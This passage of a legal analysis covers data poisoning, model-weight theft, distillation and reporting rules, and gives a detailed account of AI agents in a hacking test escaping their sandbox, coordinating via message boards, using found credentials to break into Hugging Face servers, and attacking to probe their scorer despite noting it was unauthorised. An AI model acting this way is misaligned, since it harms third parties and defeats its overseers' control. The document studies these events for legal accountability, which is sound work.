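Two parts of the CFAA, the American hacking statute, could apply. One prohibits obtaining information from a computer by accessing it without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court used a "gates up-or-down" test, as quoted in Kilovaty's *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024), under which a person either may access the computer or may not. Someone who posts poisoned text on her own website bypasses no access restriction, because the developer's crawler visits her site and collects the text.

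The other part prohibits knowingly transmitting information or code and thereby intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation. "Damage" includes harm to the integrity of a system or its data. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) thought that poisoning probably violates this provision, but they had in mind an attacker who sends bad data straight to a system that learns from its users, as Tay did. When the poisoned text is on a web page, the developer chooses to copy it, keep it and train on it. A prosecutor could argue that the page's author intended this, but that stretches the meaning of "transmission" a long way.

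| How the poison gets in | Does the attacker get past a barrier? | Likely position under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing on one's own website | No | No unauthorised access, and a damage charge is doubtful |
| Buying an expired web address that a dataset still links to | No | The same |
| Posting in open comment sections | No | The same, unless the volume of posts disrupts the websites |
| Sending false feedback to a chatbot that learns from users | No | Probably a damage offence, according to Siva Kumar and colleagues |
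| Breaking into a dataset host and changing files | Yes | A crime as soon as the attacker gets in and obtains information |

Planting the same 250 documents could therefore be a serious crime or no crime at all, depending on how they reached the dataset. The distinction makes some sense, because a break-in makes the dataset host a victim too and is easy to prove, but the accounting firm suffers the same harm either way.

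Existing law can cover some poisoning, depending on the attacker's purpose. If the backdoor makes an agent download the attacker's program, the attacker commits a hacking offence when the program runs on the victim's computer, and posting the text might count as an attempt. Someone who plants false praise for a worthless investment may be guilty of fraud. Otherwise, a false statement on a personal website is usually lawful in the United States, where the Constitution protects many lies that cause no recognised legal harm. A law against "posting false text that an AI might read" would also criminalise the work of novelists and of the journalist in the hot dog example.

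EU law is similarly unclear. Member states must make it a crime to seriously hinder an information system by inputting data intentionally and without right. Breaking into a dataset host would usually involve the separate offence of illegal access, but it is hard to say that the owner of a web page "inputs" data into a model that someone else trains a year later.

### Artists who alter their own images

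Some people poison training data openly and believe they are in the right. Researchers at the University of Chicago under Ben Zhao developed two free tools for artists. Glaze makes small changes to an image that distort how the artist's style appears to a model, so the model can't imitate it well. Nightshade goes further and makes the model learn something false. In Communications of the ACM, Zhao gives the example of a cat picture that looks unchanged to people but that a model processes as having the features of a dog. If a company trains a model on enough of these pictures, it will generate dogs when customers ask for cats.

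The Markup (2023) published a defense of such tools by a writer whose work had gone into AI models without payment or permission. The artists argue that they own the pictures and may alter them as they like, and that a company is harmed only if it takes the pictures. Zhao aims to make training on unlicensed images too risky, particularly for companies that ignore opt-out lists. Artists have legal alternatives, and Ropes & Gray (2026) lists copyright infringement, breach of contract and CFAA violations among the claims that website owners bring against scrapers. But few illustrators can afford a federal lawsuit, and altering an image costs them almost nothing.

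Developers can reply that copying public images for training is often lawful, so there may be no theft to defend against. An altered image can also affect a university that had permission to use it, not just a company that ignored an opt-out, especially after other people have reposted it. A user who asks the model for a cat and gets a dog has done nothing wrong either. Nightshade's users may be easier to accuse of intending damage than most people who post odd text, because the tool is advertised as a way to damage models.

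Bick (2024) calls poisoning AI a "legal self-help technique". Courts allow property owners some self-help, such as building a high fence, but within limits. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), Iowa's Supreme Court held the owners of an empty farmhouse liable after their shotgun trap wounded a man who had come to steal old bottles. Nightshade is much closer to the fence, since it injures nobody and mostly spoils the value of what the company took. Artists who have formally opted out have the strongest case in Europe, where copyright law generally permits commercial data mining only if the owner has not reserved their rights. Glaze should be easier to defend than Nightshade, because artists use it to prevent imitation, not to break a model. An artist who hid a command in an image that deleted the files of anyone using the model would be in a similar position to the farmhouse owners.

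The practical stakes may be small. Brown Political Review argues that the tools give artists a false sense of security and that disrupting a large model would take millions of altered images. Nightshade's developers reported that fewer than a hundred could corrupt a single subject, such as dogs, in one popular image model. Both could be true, because corrupting one subject is much easier than disrupting a whole model. Other researchers have since built software that detects the changes and largely removes them.

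### What records of origin would settle

A developer could keep a record of every training document, with its web address, the date it was copied, the dataset it came from, and a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. After an incident, an investigator could find out whether a suspicious document was in the data, when it arrived and who supplied it. If a breach at a dataset host changed some files, every developer could check whether it had used the altered versions. The records would also help developers filter data better. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of the same page from different dates and treating newly added comments as riskier.

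Storage would be cheap. A developer that trains on 15 trillion tokens, in documents that average 1,000 tokens, would have 15 billion documents. At 200 bytes per record, the index would take up 3 terabytes and cost $60 a month to store, assuming a monthly price of 2 cents per gigabyte. Keeping the text as well would take about 60 terabytes and cost $1,200 a month. Images and video would cost far more, but still little compared with training.

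The main drawbacks of requiring developers to keep records of their training data are legal and commercial. A complete list of sources would help competitors and copyright owners who want to sue. Training data include personal information, so keeping exact copies for years creates duties under the GDPR and gives thieves another target. A volunteer group might stop publishing datasets if it had to document billions of pages. A sensible rule could require developers to keep the records confidentially and disclose relevant parts to a court or regulator, but require only cryptographic fingerprints and dates from small dataset makers.

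Records would not identify an anonymous commenter or show which of many innocent-looking examples changed a model's behaviour. They are also less useful when a developer has a model rewrite web pages before training, which is increasingly common. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed planted gibberish but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims, in new words that no longer match the original's fingerprint. The developer would have to record which page each rewritten text came from, since no other company in the chain could.

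## Who answers when a model's weights are stolen?

A developer that trains on poisoned data may be sued, but one whose weights are stolen starts out as the victim and has good remedies under American and European law. The thief can also strip the safeguards from the copy and use it to attack people who have never dealt with the developer, and the law offers those people much less help.

Publicly confirmed thefts are rare. Meta's first Llama model leaked in March 2023, about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its older models. Neither leak involved a break-in. No theft of a leading model's weights seems to have been publicly confirmed in 2025 or 2026, though some may have gone unnoticed.

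### What the developer can recover

Weights fit trade-secret law well. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't have it and its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. An EU directive from the same year sets much the same conditions. The weights of a closed model are secret and obviously valuable, so a dispute would mostly be about whether the owner's measures to protect them were reasonable.

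A company can keep trade secret protection without perfect security. In *E.I. duPont v. Christopher* (1970), photographers working for an undisclosed client flew over a half-built DuPont chemical plant to record a secret process. A federal appeals court held that DuPont did not have to put a roof over the construction site to keep its protection. A developer that limits and logs access to its weights would probably be protected too, even if a foreign intelligence service could still get to them.

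Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, the developer can ask a court to bar the thief from using the model and to award the developer's losses plus the thief's profits. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount. The Act can also apply to foreign companies. Engineers who left Motorola for Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, took thousands of documents and source code. A jury awarded Motorola about $765 million in 2020, which the judge later reduced. In 2024 an appeals court held that the Act covered even Hytera's sales abroad, because the company had promoted the radios at American trade shows.

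Trade-secret protection fails when the thief publishes the weights. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California court refused to ban someone from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because so many websites had already copied it that it was probably no longer secret. Copyright may not help either, because American copyright covers only works by human authors, and no human wrote the numbers in a model. Meta sent copyright notices to websites after the Llama leak, but copies stayed easy to find.

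An outsider who breaks into a developer's network to copy weights commits an ordinary hacking offence. An employee with permission to open the files may not, because liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depends only on whether the person was allowed access. Prosecutors therefore charge insiders with stealing trade secrets, which carries up to ten years in prison per count, or with economic espionage, which carries up to fifteen. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

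### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The leading American case about stolen AI technology involved hardware and software rather than model weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of them work together as a supercomputer, and a custom network card. While still at Google, Ding was founding an AI company in China, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

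In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted the former Google engineer Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence and upheld the others, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. Ding had applied for a Chinese government talent programme, but the judge found no sign that he meant to give secrets to anyone in it or elsewhere in the government. The evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

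The seven remaining counts carried up to 70 years in total. Chhabria imposed one year minus a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding has appealed. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). Hess (2026) puts the number of Chinese entities at five in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

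An engineer who copied weights to start a company abroad would face much the same law. The trade-secret charge would probably be easier to prove than it was against Ding, because weights are one identifiable file. A thief can pick up some know-how from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. The espionage charge would be just as hard to prove, unless investigators found a link to a government rather than just a country.

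### When a stolen model harms a stranger

Suppose criminals steal a developer's best model, train it briefly to stop refusing requests, and use it to break into a private clinic. The clinic closes for a week and loses $400,000 in fees, and a patient is injured when an infusion pump fails. Nobody can find the criminals. The developer had left a copy of the weights on a poorly protected server.

The patient and the clinic could both sue the developer for negligence. The developer would reply that it owed them no duty and that the criminals' intervening act caused the harm. American courts have reached different results on this argument in cases about stolen vehicles. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), California's Supreme Court held that a driver who had left her key in the ignition was not liable to a man whom the thief injured. A year later, in *Richardson v. Ham*, the same court held a construction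 company liable for leaving a bulldozer unlocked overnight. A group of young men had started it and couldn't stop it, and it went about a mile, through people's homes. The court thought a runaway bulldozer was dangerous enough to justify a duty that it had not imposed for an ordinary car.

The developer of a weak model could compare it to the car. The patient would compare it to the bulldozer, which is the better comparison if the developer's own tests showed that the model could break into company networks. The patient's case would be stronger if a statute required a particular level of security for weights, but no American law does. In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a federal appeals court held the owner of a stolen truck liable, largely because a traffic regulation required drivers to lock their vehicles.

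Even if the developer owed the patient a duty, the patient would have to prove that the criminals used this developer's model and that the attack would have failed without it. Proving which model they used may depend on seizing their computers. The developer would also argue that the attack could have succeeded with a free model. The clinic has an additional problem because its lost fees are pure economic loss.

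The Product Liability Directive gives the patient very little help. A manufacturer escapes liability by proving that it never released the product to the market or brought it into use. If criminals stole the model before its release, the developer should win on that defence alone. If the developer had already sold access to the model online, the patient could argue that it had placed the same model on the market. But in a 2006 case under the older directive, the EU's top court held that a product enters circulation when it leaves the manufacturer's production process and enters a marketing process. A copy stolen from a hacked server has left the production process but has not entered a marketing process.

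The developer could also point out that the criminals made the dangerous version by removing the safeguards. The patient might reply that safeguards anyone can remove in an afternoon are defective. That argument would make every downloadable model defective, and a court would probably hesitate to accept that conclusion.

### Thefts that nobody has to report

*California SB 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their removal, counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer that discovers on 1 March that someone has copied its best model therefore has no duty under this provision to tell the state. If the copy causes an injury on 1 June, the developer has 15 days from discovering the injury to file a report.

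The law also sets a 24-hour deadline for emergencies, but only for events that already count as critical safety incidents. A theft that has hurt no one yet normally doesn't count, even if it threatens to kill people the next day.

A second part of the definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The statute counts the loss of intangible property towards its $1 billion threshold, and a leading model's weights could be worth more than that. But the incident must involve a frontier model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. An employee stealing the weights on a hard drive would not meet that condition. A model that copied its own weights to an outside server might qualify, if a court accepted that a developer has "lost" property it still holds.

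Legislators deliberately narrowed the definition of an incident. One amendment limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The state can still act indirectly through the framework that each large developer publishes. If a theft became known and the developer lacked the protection its framework promised, the attorney general could seek a penalty.

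New York nearly took a different approach with its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The New York State Senate's earlier version of the bill covered theft, accidental release or "escape" of a model's weights if the event provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The theft of a model that was good at hacking would probably have met that condition by itself. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with a near copy of SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and legislators restored a few stricter terms through negotiation. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's wording about death or bodily injury.

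| | SB 53 | RAISE, earlier bill | RAISE, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights that has hurt no one | Normally no report | Report if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm | Normally no report |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

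New York's amended RAISE Act applies from January 2027 and gives victims no right to sue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York will get reports sooner than California, but both states require them for the same few thefts.

Limits on reporting the theft of a model's weights are hard to defend. A stolen copy can't be recalled, so officials can do the most in the days after a theft, when they can warn hospitals, look for the servers running the model, or ask other developers whether the same group has attacked them. The usual reason for limiting reporting, to spare companies from reporting trivial events, doesn't apply to the theft of a frontier model's weights.

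### How well developers must guard their weights

Most discussion of weight security uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably keep out:

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
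| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading state agency | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

The report recommends keeping all copies of the weights in a few closely monitored places, giving fewer people access, and hiring attackers to test the defences. In its assessment, no developer could reach SL5 without several more years of work and help from governments.

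Some of these defences are practical because models are large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. If its servers can send out no more than 1 gigabyte an hour, a thief needs 2,000 hours, or about 83 days, to copy it over the network. That gives the developer time to notice, but the limit doesn't stop an employee who can remove a disk.

In Europe, Article 55 of the AI Act requires "adequate" protection for the largest models, and a voluntary code of practice explains what that means. A March 2025 draft of the code set a minimum of RAND's security level SL3. The final text dropped that minimum, and each developer instead chooses its security measures to meet its own "Security Goal", which states the attackers it means to resist, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes. The goal must cover insiders and outside attackers who don't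 work for a state, which comes close to SL3. It must cover state attackers only if the developer expects them to attack.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also says that appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art". A regulator could use that sentence against a developer whose security lagged behind its competitors', but would have more difficulty if security was weak across the whole industry.

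Developers' public commitments are in the same range. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a standard that was meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders but expressly excluded state attackers and sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's scale and recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that developers generally don't publish the level they have reached, so these commitments show only their targets.

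The law mostly doesn't require developers to protect frontier models against the attackers with the most reason to steal them, and developers mostly don't promise to. It may be unreasonable to expect a company to stop a foreign intelligence service on its own, and a court hearing a negligence claim would probably agree. But then whoever the stolen model harms bears the risk of such a theft.

### Export controls

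The United States came close to regulating weights through trade law. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also attached security conditions to storing such weights overseas. These conditions mattered more for theft, because a thief would ignore the licence requirement. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies would have had to comply.

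The government still has its general export powers, which the Commerce Department used in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication. Officials can evidently, at short notice, stop a developer from offering a model. But they have no standing rule on how developers must protect the weights of the models they keep, and export law provides no compensation for people harmed by a stolen model.

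### Copying the answers instead of the weights

A competitor can copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights by sending the model a great many questions and training a new model on the answers. This is called distillation. Many developers distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, which is uncontroversial, but distilling someone else's model is disputed.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of those to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to a congressional committee that month. Google reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract Gemini's reasoning.

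Training a competing model on another model's answers is hard to classify legally as theft. The developer sold the answers, and its terms usually give customers the rights to them. The answers may have no copyright, for the same reason that weights may have none. American trade-secret law also expressly allows reverse engineering, which means studying a product to find out how it works. The copier has clearly broken a contract, because developers' terms forbid customers to train competing models on the output. A developer can close the accounts and sue, but it may struggle to prove its damages or collect them from a company in China.

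Two American precedents are more helpful to developers. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a competitor's program had collected millions of life insurance quotes from a public website. An appeals court held that taking so much of a database could be improper under trade-secret law, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A developer could argue that its model is likewise a secret, revealed one answer at a time. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when it kept using Facebook after a formal demand to stop and got around a technical block. Someone who opens new accounts after a ban is in a similar position.

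The Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would protect developers by having the government identify foreign companies that copy American models through distillation, and by allowing sanctions on them. An earlier version of the RAISE Act aimed to protect the public. It treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself, so its maker could owe the same safety duties. The amended act counts only the computing power used in training, and a distilled model needs far less of that. A copy could therefore have many of the original's dangerous abilities and few of its safeguards, and its maker could owe none of the same legal duties.

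### Does theft matter if similar models are free?

Sceptics argue that stolen weights add little to the danger, because anyone can download capable models legally. The best downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones, and their users can remove the safeguards as easily as a thief can.

This is partly right, and regulators have accepted it. Requiring SL3 for a model makes no sense when an equally capable one is on a public website. The EU's code exempts a developer from its security commitment for any model less capable than one already available to download. The January 2025 export rule had a similar exception.

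For the most capable models, though, a few months matter a lot. Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in hospital software, and free models will be able to do so eight months later. Developers can use those months to let defenders find and repair the flaws first. If a thief takes the weights in the first week, defenders lose nearly all of that time, and if the model is unreleased, they may not know that they need to hurry.

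Stealing a model also makes it easier to attack the businesses that run it. Someone who has the weights can run unlimited tests in private to find hidden instructions that the model obeys, and then use them against every one of those businesses. An equally capable free model would be a less reliable guide, because attacks that work on one model only sometimes work on another.

In court, however, the sceptics' argument helps the developer, whatever its merits as policy. The injured patient has to show that the attack would not have happened without the stolen model, and each new free model makes that harder to prove. The developer doesn't have this problem when it sues the thief, because it can claim the profits the thief made from the stolen weights.

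## Who is liable when an AI agent breaks into a system unasked?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it was soon clear whose agents they were, but no human seems to have intended the break-in. Hacking laws mostly punish people who mean to get into someone else's computer, so prosecutors have a weak case. Criminals who use a stolen model to hack a clinic, by contrast, do intend the break-in, so they are guilty of a crime even if the police never find them.

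### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code, working alone and without internet access. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards in its public products to measure the models' full ability. The test's makers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. OpenAI later found that none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

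OpenAI's technical report describes several warnings that the company had. In May, agents in training began leaving messages for each other on an internal service that supplied them with software, and by 26 May some agents had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both problems around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents then overloaded the service, which failed on 4 July. The next day, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service. Staff took it offline and began blocking the weaknesses they had found, then restarted the hacking tests on 7 July.

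By 8 July agents were online again and had set up a new message board. Two days later one of them found login credentials for Hugging Face accounts on the public internet and shared them with the others. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the agents had also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

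Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, but the company did not yet connect it with Hugging Face. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

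OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, released its own findings the same day, after two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

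METR also found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. According to OpenAI, one wrote in its reasoning, "This is arguably unauthorized". The same words from an employee who then carried on would be strong evidence of intent. An agent's reasoning is at most evidence of what its developer could have learned by reading it, because legal intent has to be a person's.

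METR's report is less useful for determining what people at OpenAI knew. It did not cover the May incidents or the company's own investigation, and METR relied heavily on AI tools, which it calls "often-unreliable", to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

Sources disagree about how long the attack lasted. California's attorney general gives roughly two and a half days, which fits the dates in OpenAI's report. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) gives six days, perhaps because it counts from 8 July, when the agents set up the new message board. The law firm Ballard Spahr refers to about 17,000 actions in under two days.

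Other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed its own tests because of OpenAI's disclosure and found the break-ins that its misconfigured exercises had caused. Meta also disclosed that a model had hacked a real system during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

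### What the federal hacking law requires

The CFAA matters to Hugging Face as well as to prosecutors, because a victim whose losses reach $5,000 in a year can sue under it. But the victim has to show that someone violated the Act, so the claim depends on the same state of mind as a prosecution. The main provisions are:

| Provision | What it prohibits | State of mind about the access | State of mind about the damage |
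|---|---|---|---|
| 1030(a)(2) | Obtaining information through unauthorised access | Intentional | No damage needed |
| 1030(a)(5)(A) | Transmitting a program, code or command that damages a computer | No access needed, but the transmission must be knowing | Intentional |
| 1030(a)(5)(B) | Damaging a computer through unauthorised access | Intentional | Reckless |
| 1030(a)(5)(C) | Causing damage and loss through unauthorised access | Intentional | None required |

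A separate provision on computer fraud requires intent to defraud, which seems even less likely here. Intentional damage also fits poorly, because nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted to harm Hugging Face's systems.

Lawyers have therefore concentrated on reckless damage. In *AI Gone Rogue*, a Ballard Spahr client alert, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest that a prosecutor might argue that OpenAI told a highly capable model to exploit software, deliberately disabled its safeguards and left it with a restricted link to the outside world. A jury could then find that the company consciously ignored a known risk.

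The evidence for recklessness is quite strong. OpenAI staff had seen agents reach the internet in May and take over an internal service by July, and they restarted the tests two days after shutting that service down. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI also found the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold in ChatGPT's set-up. OpenAI could reply that a developer has to test a model without safeguards to learn which ones it needs, and that staff had blocked the known routes before restarting. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document such decisions as a defence, but the same documents would also show that the company knew about the risk.

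But even if OpenAI was reckless, that would not be enough, because the Act applies "reckless" only to the damage and still requires the access to be intentional. A man who drives much too fast, loses control and ends up in his neighbour's garden was reckless, but he didn't enter the garden intentionally. Provision (a)(5)(C) has a looser rule on damage, but it also requires intentional access.

Cohen and colleagues cite two precedents that seem to help prosecutors. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student who had released a program that copied itself across the early internet. It spread much faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. The court held that prosecutors had to prove he intended the access, but not the damage. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a car owner complained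 that a remote software update had damaged his car. A federal judge found that he had adequately alleged intent under the CFAA, although Porsche had not meant to cause damage.

Neither case solves the problem. Morris didn't choose each computer, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to show that anyone at OpenAI had Hugging Face in mind. But Morris wanted his program to enter strangers' computers, whereas OpenAI's staff wanted their agents to break into test targets that the company was allowed to attack. Porsche, like Morris, intended the access, since it meant its update to reach customers' cars. *Bowen* is an even weaker precedent because the judge was deciding whether the lawsuit could continue and had to assume the owner's allegations were true.

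### Whose intention counts?

A company can commit a federal crime through its employees, if they act within their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. The prosecutor normally has to find an employee with the required state of mind, and an AI agent is not an employee. *Autonomous Hacking*, a client advisory by the law firm Alston & Bird, distinguishes three situations:

- A user tells an agent to hack someone. The agent is a tool and the user is guilty.
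- A user gives a capable agent a broad or vague task, and it hacks someone along the way. The outcome may depend on how foreseeable the hacking was.
- An agent hacks someone in a way that neither its developer nor its user could reasonably have expected. Criminal intent is then very hard to prove.

OpenAI's case falls between the last two. Nobody told the agents to leave the test environment, but their task was hacking and earlier agents had got out. Alston & Bird accept that ignored warnings and disabled safeguards could change the analysis. But foreseeability is mainly a test of negligence, and a court would have to read "intentionally" very broadly to convict a company of something it only should have expected.

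Prosecutors might try to prove wilful blindness, which can substitute for knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The Court expressly said that recklessness is not enough. OpenAI missed warnings, but it also investigated the outage, found the takeover and reported the weakness to the software's maker. That looks more like an inadequate investigation than a deliberate effort to avoid knowing. Evidence that someone at OpenAI had emailed staff to stop looking would reverse that assessment.

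A court could also combine what different employees knew. One team had seen disallowed internet access in May, while the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the agents' message board. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together the knowledge of a bank's employees. Other courts have been wary of the idea, and combined knowledge does not easily establish an intention that no employee had.

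Intent would be easiest to show if the developer had ignored a warning from the victim. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon sued Perplexity over an AI browser that used customers' passwords to shop for them. A federal judge granted a preliminary injunction after finding that Amazon would probably succeed on some of its claims, largely because Perplexity continued after Amazon had expressly withdrawn permission. The judge applied ordinary hacking law and did not ask whether a human had directed each visit. An appeals court has suspended the injunction while it considers the case. By the judge's reasoning, OpenAI would have faced a serious risk of liability if it had let its agents continue after Hugging Face complained, but it did not know about the attack until it was over.

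Hugging Face would face another obstacle in a civil case because the CFAA does not allow victims to sue for the negligent design or manufacture of software. OpenAI could argue that this rules out a claim about how it trained and contained its models. Hugging Face could reply that it is suing over a break-in, which is a fair description of what happened, but it would still have to prove that the break-in was intentional.

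An executive order of June 2026 directs the Justice Department to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI agents, but it can't change what the CFAA requires. The Hawley–Murphy bill could change the Act by extending it to careless developers.

### The lawsuit by LASST

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court with the law firm Gerstein Harrow. The suit relies on California's computer crime law, section 502 of the Penal Code. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that this law applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or *causes* someone or something to access it. Section 502 is easier to apply to an AI agent than the CFAA, because OpenAI plainly caused the access, in the ordinary sense, by running the agents.

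LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. It alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). According to OpenAI's own report, which may help LASST, agents had already used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, but LASST's case would be much stronger if staff knew about the May activity before they restarted the tests.

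Under section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". This rules out what would be OpenAI's most obvious defence, that the agents acted on their own. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal reached a similar result for a chatbot without any special statute.

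The section takes away only one defence, so it doesn't close the gap that Weil describes. The claimant still has to prove every part of the claim, including knowledge where the law requires it. OpenAI can argue that nobody at the company knew without blaming the AI. Defendants can also still dispute causation and foreseeability. The section therefore matters most for negligence claims, where a developer might otherwise argue that an agent's independent decision broke the chain of causation.

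LASST also has trouble showing that it is entitled to sue. Section 502 gives the owner or lessee of the computer or data a right to compensation, but LASST is neither. It therefore sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a claimant treat a violation of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice. Since 2004, private claimants under that law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. LASST says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators, civil society groups and the public about the incident instead of doing other work.

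That may be enough. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue an insurer because the association's staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to an insurer policy that threatened its existing mission. Work done to prepare the lawsuit didn't count. LASST can argue that its mission is safe technology and that it responded to a threat to that mission. OpenAI can argue that such a group briefs people about AI incidents anyway, so LASST lost nothing. The doctors' association was also protecting members who dealt with the insurer, while LASST has no such connection with Hugging Face.

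Hugging Face could avoid this problem by bringing its own suit. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that his group acted because the company, "the obvious potential plaintiff", had not, and that he suspected "structural reasons" for its inaction. Victims in the AI industry may depend on the large developers as customers or partners, so rules that only the victim can enforce may go unused.

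LASST is asking the court to forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, and is not seeking damages. That order would do little by itself, because criminal law already prohibits this and the next escape may also happen without anyone's knowledge. LASST's request for a ban on unfair business practices that threaten serious harm to the public is more useful, because a judge could use it to require isolated test networks or better monitoring. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

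### The attorney general's lawsuit

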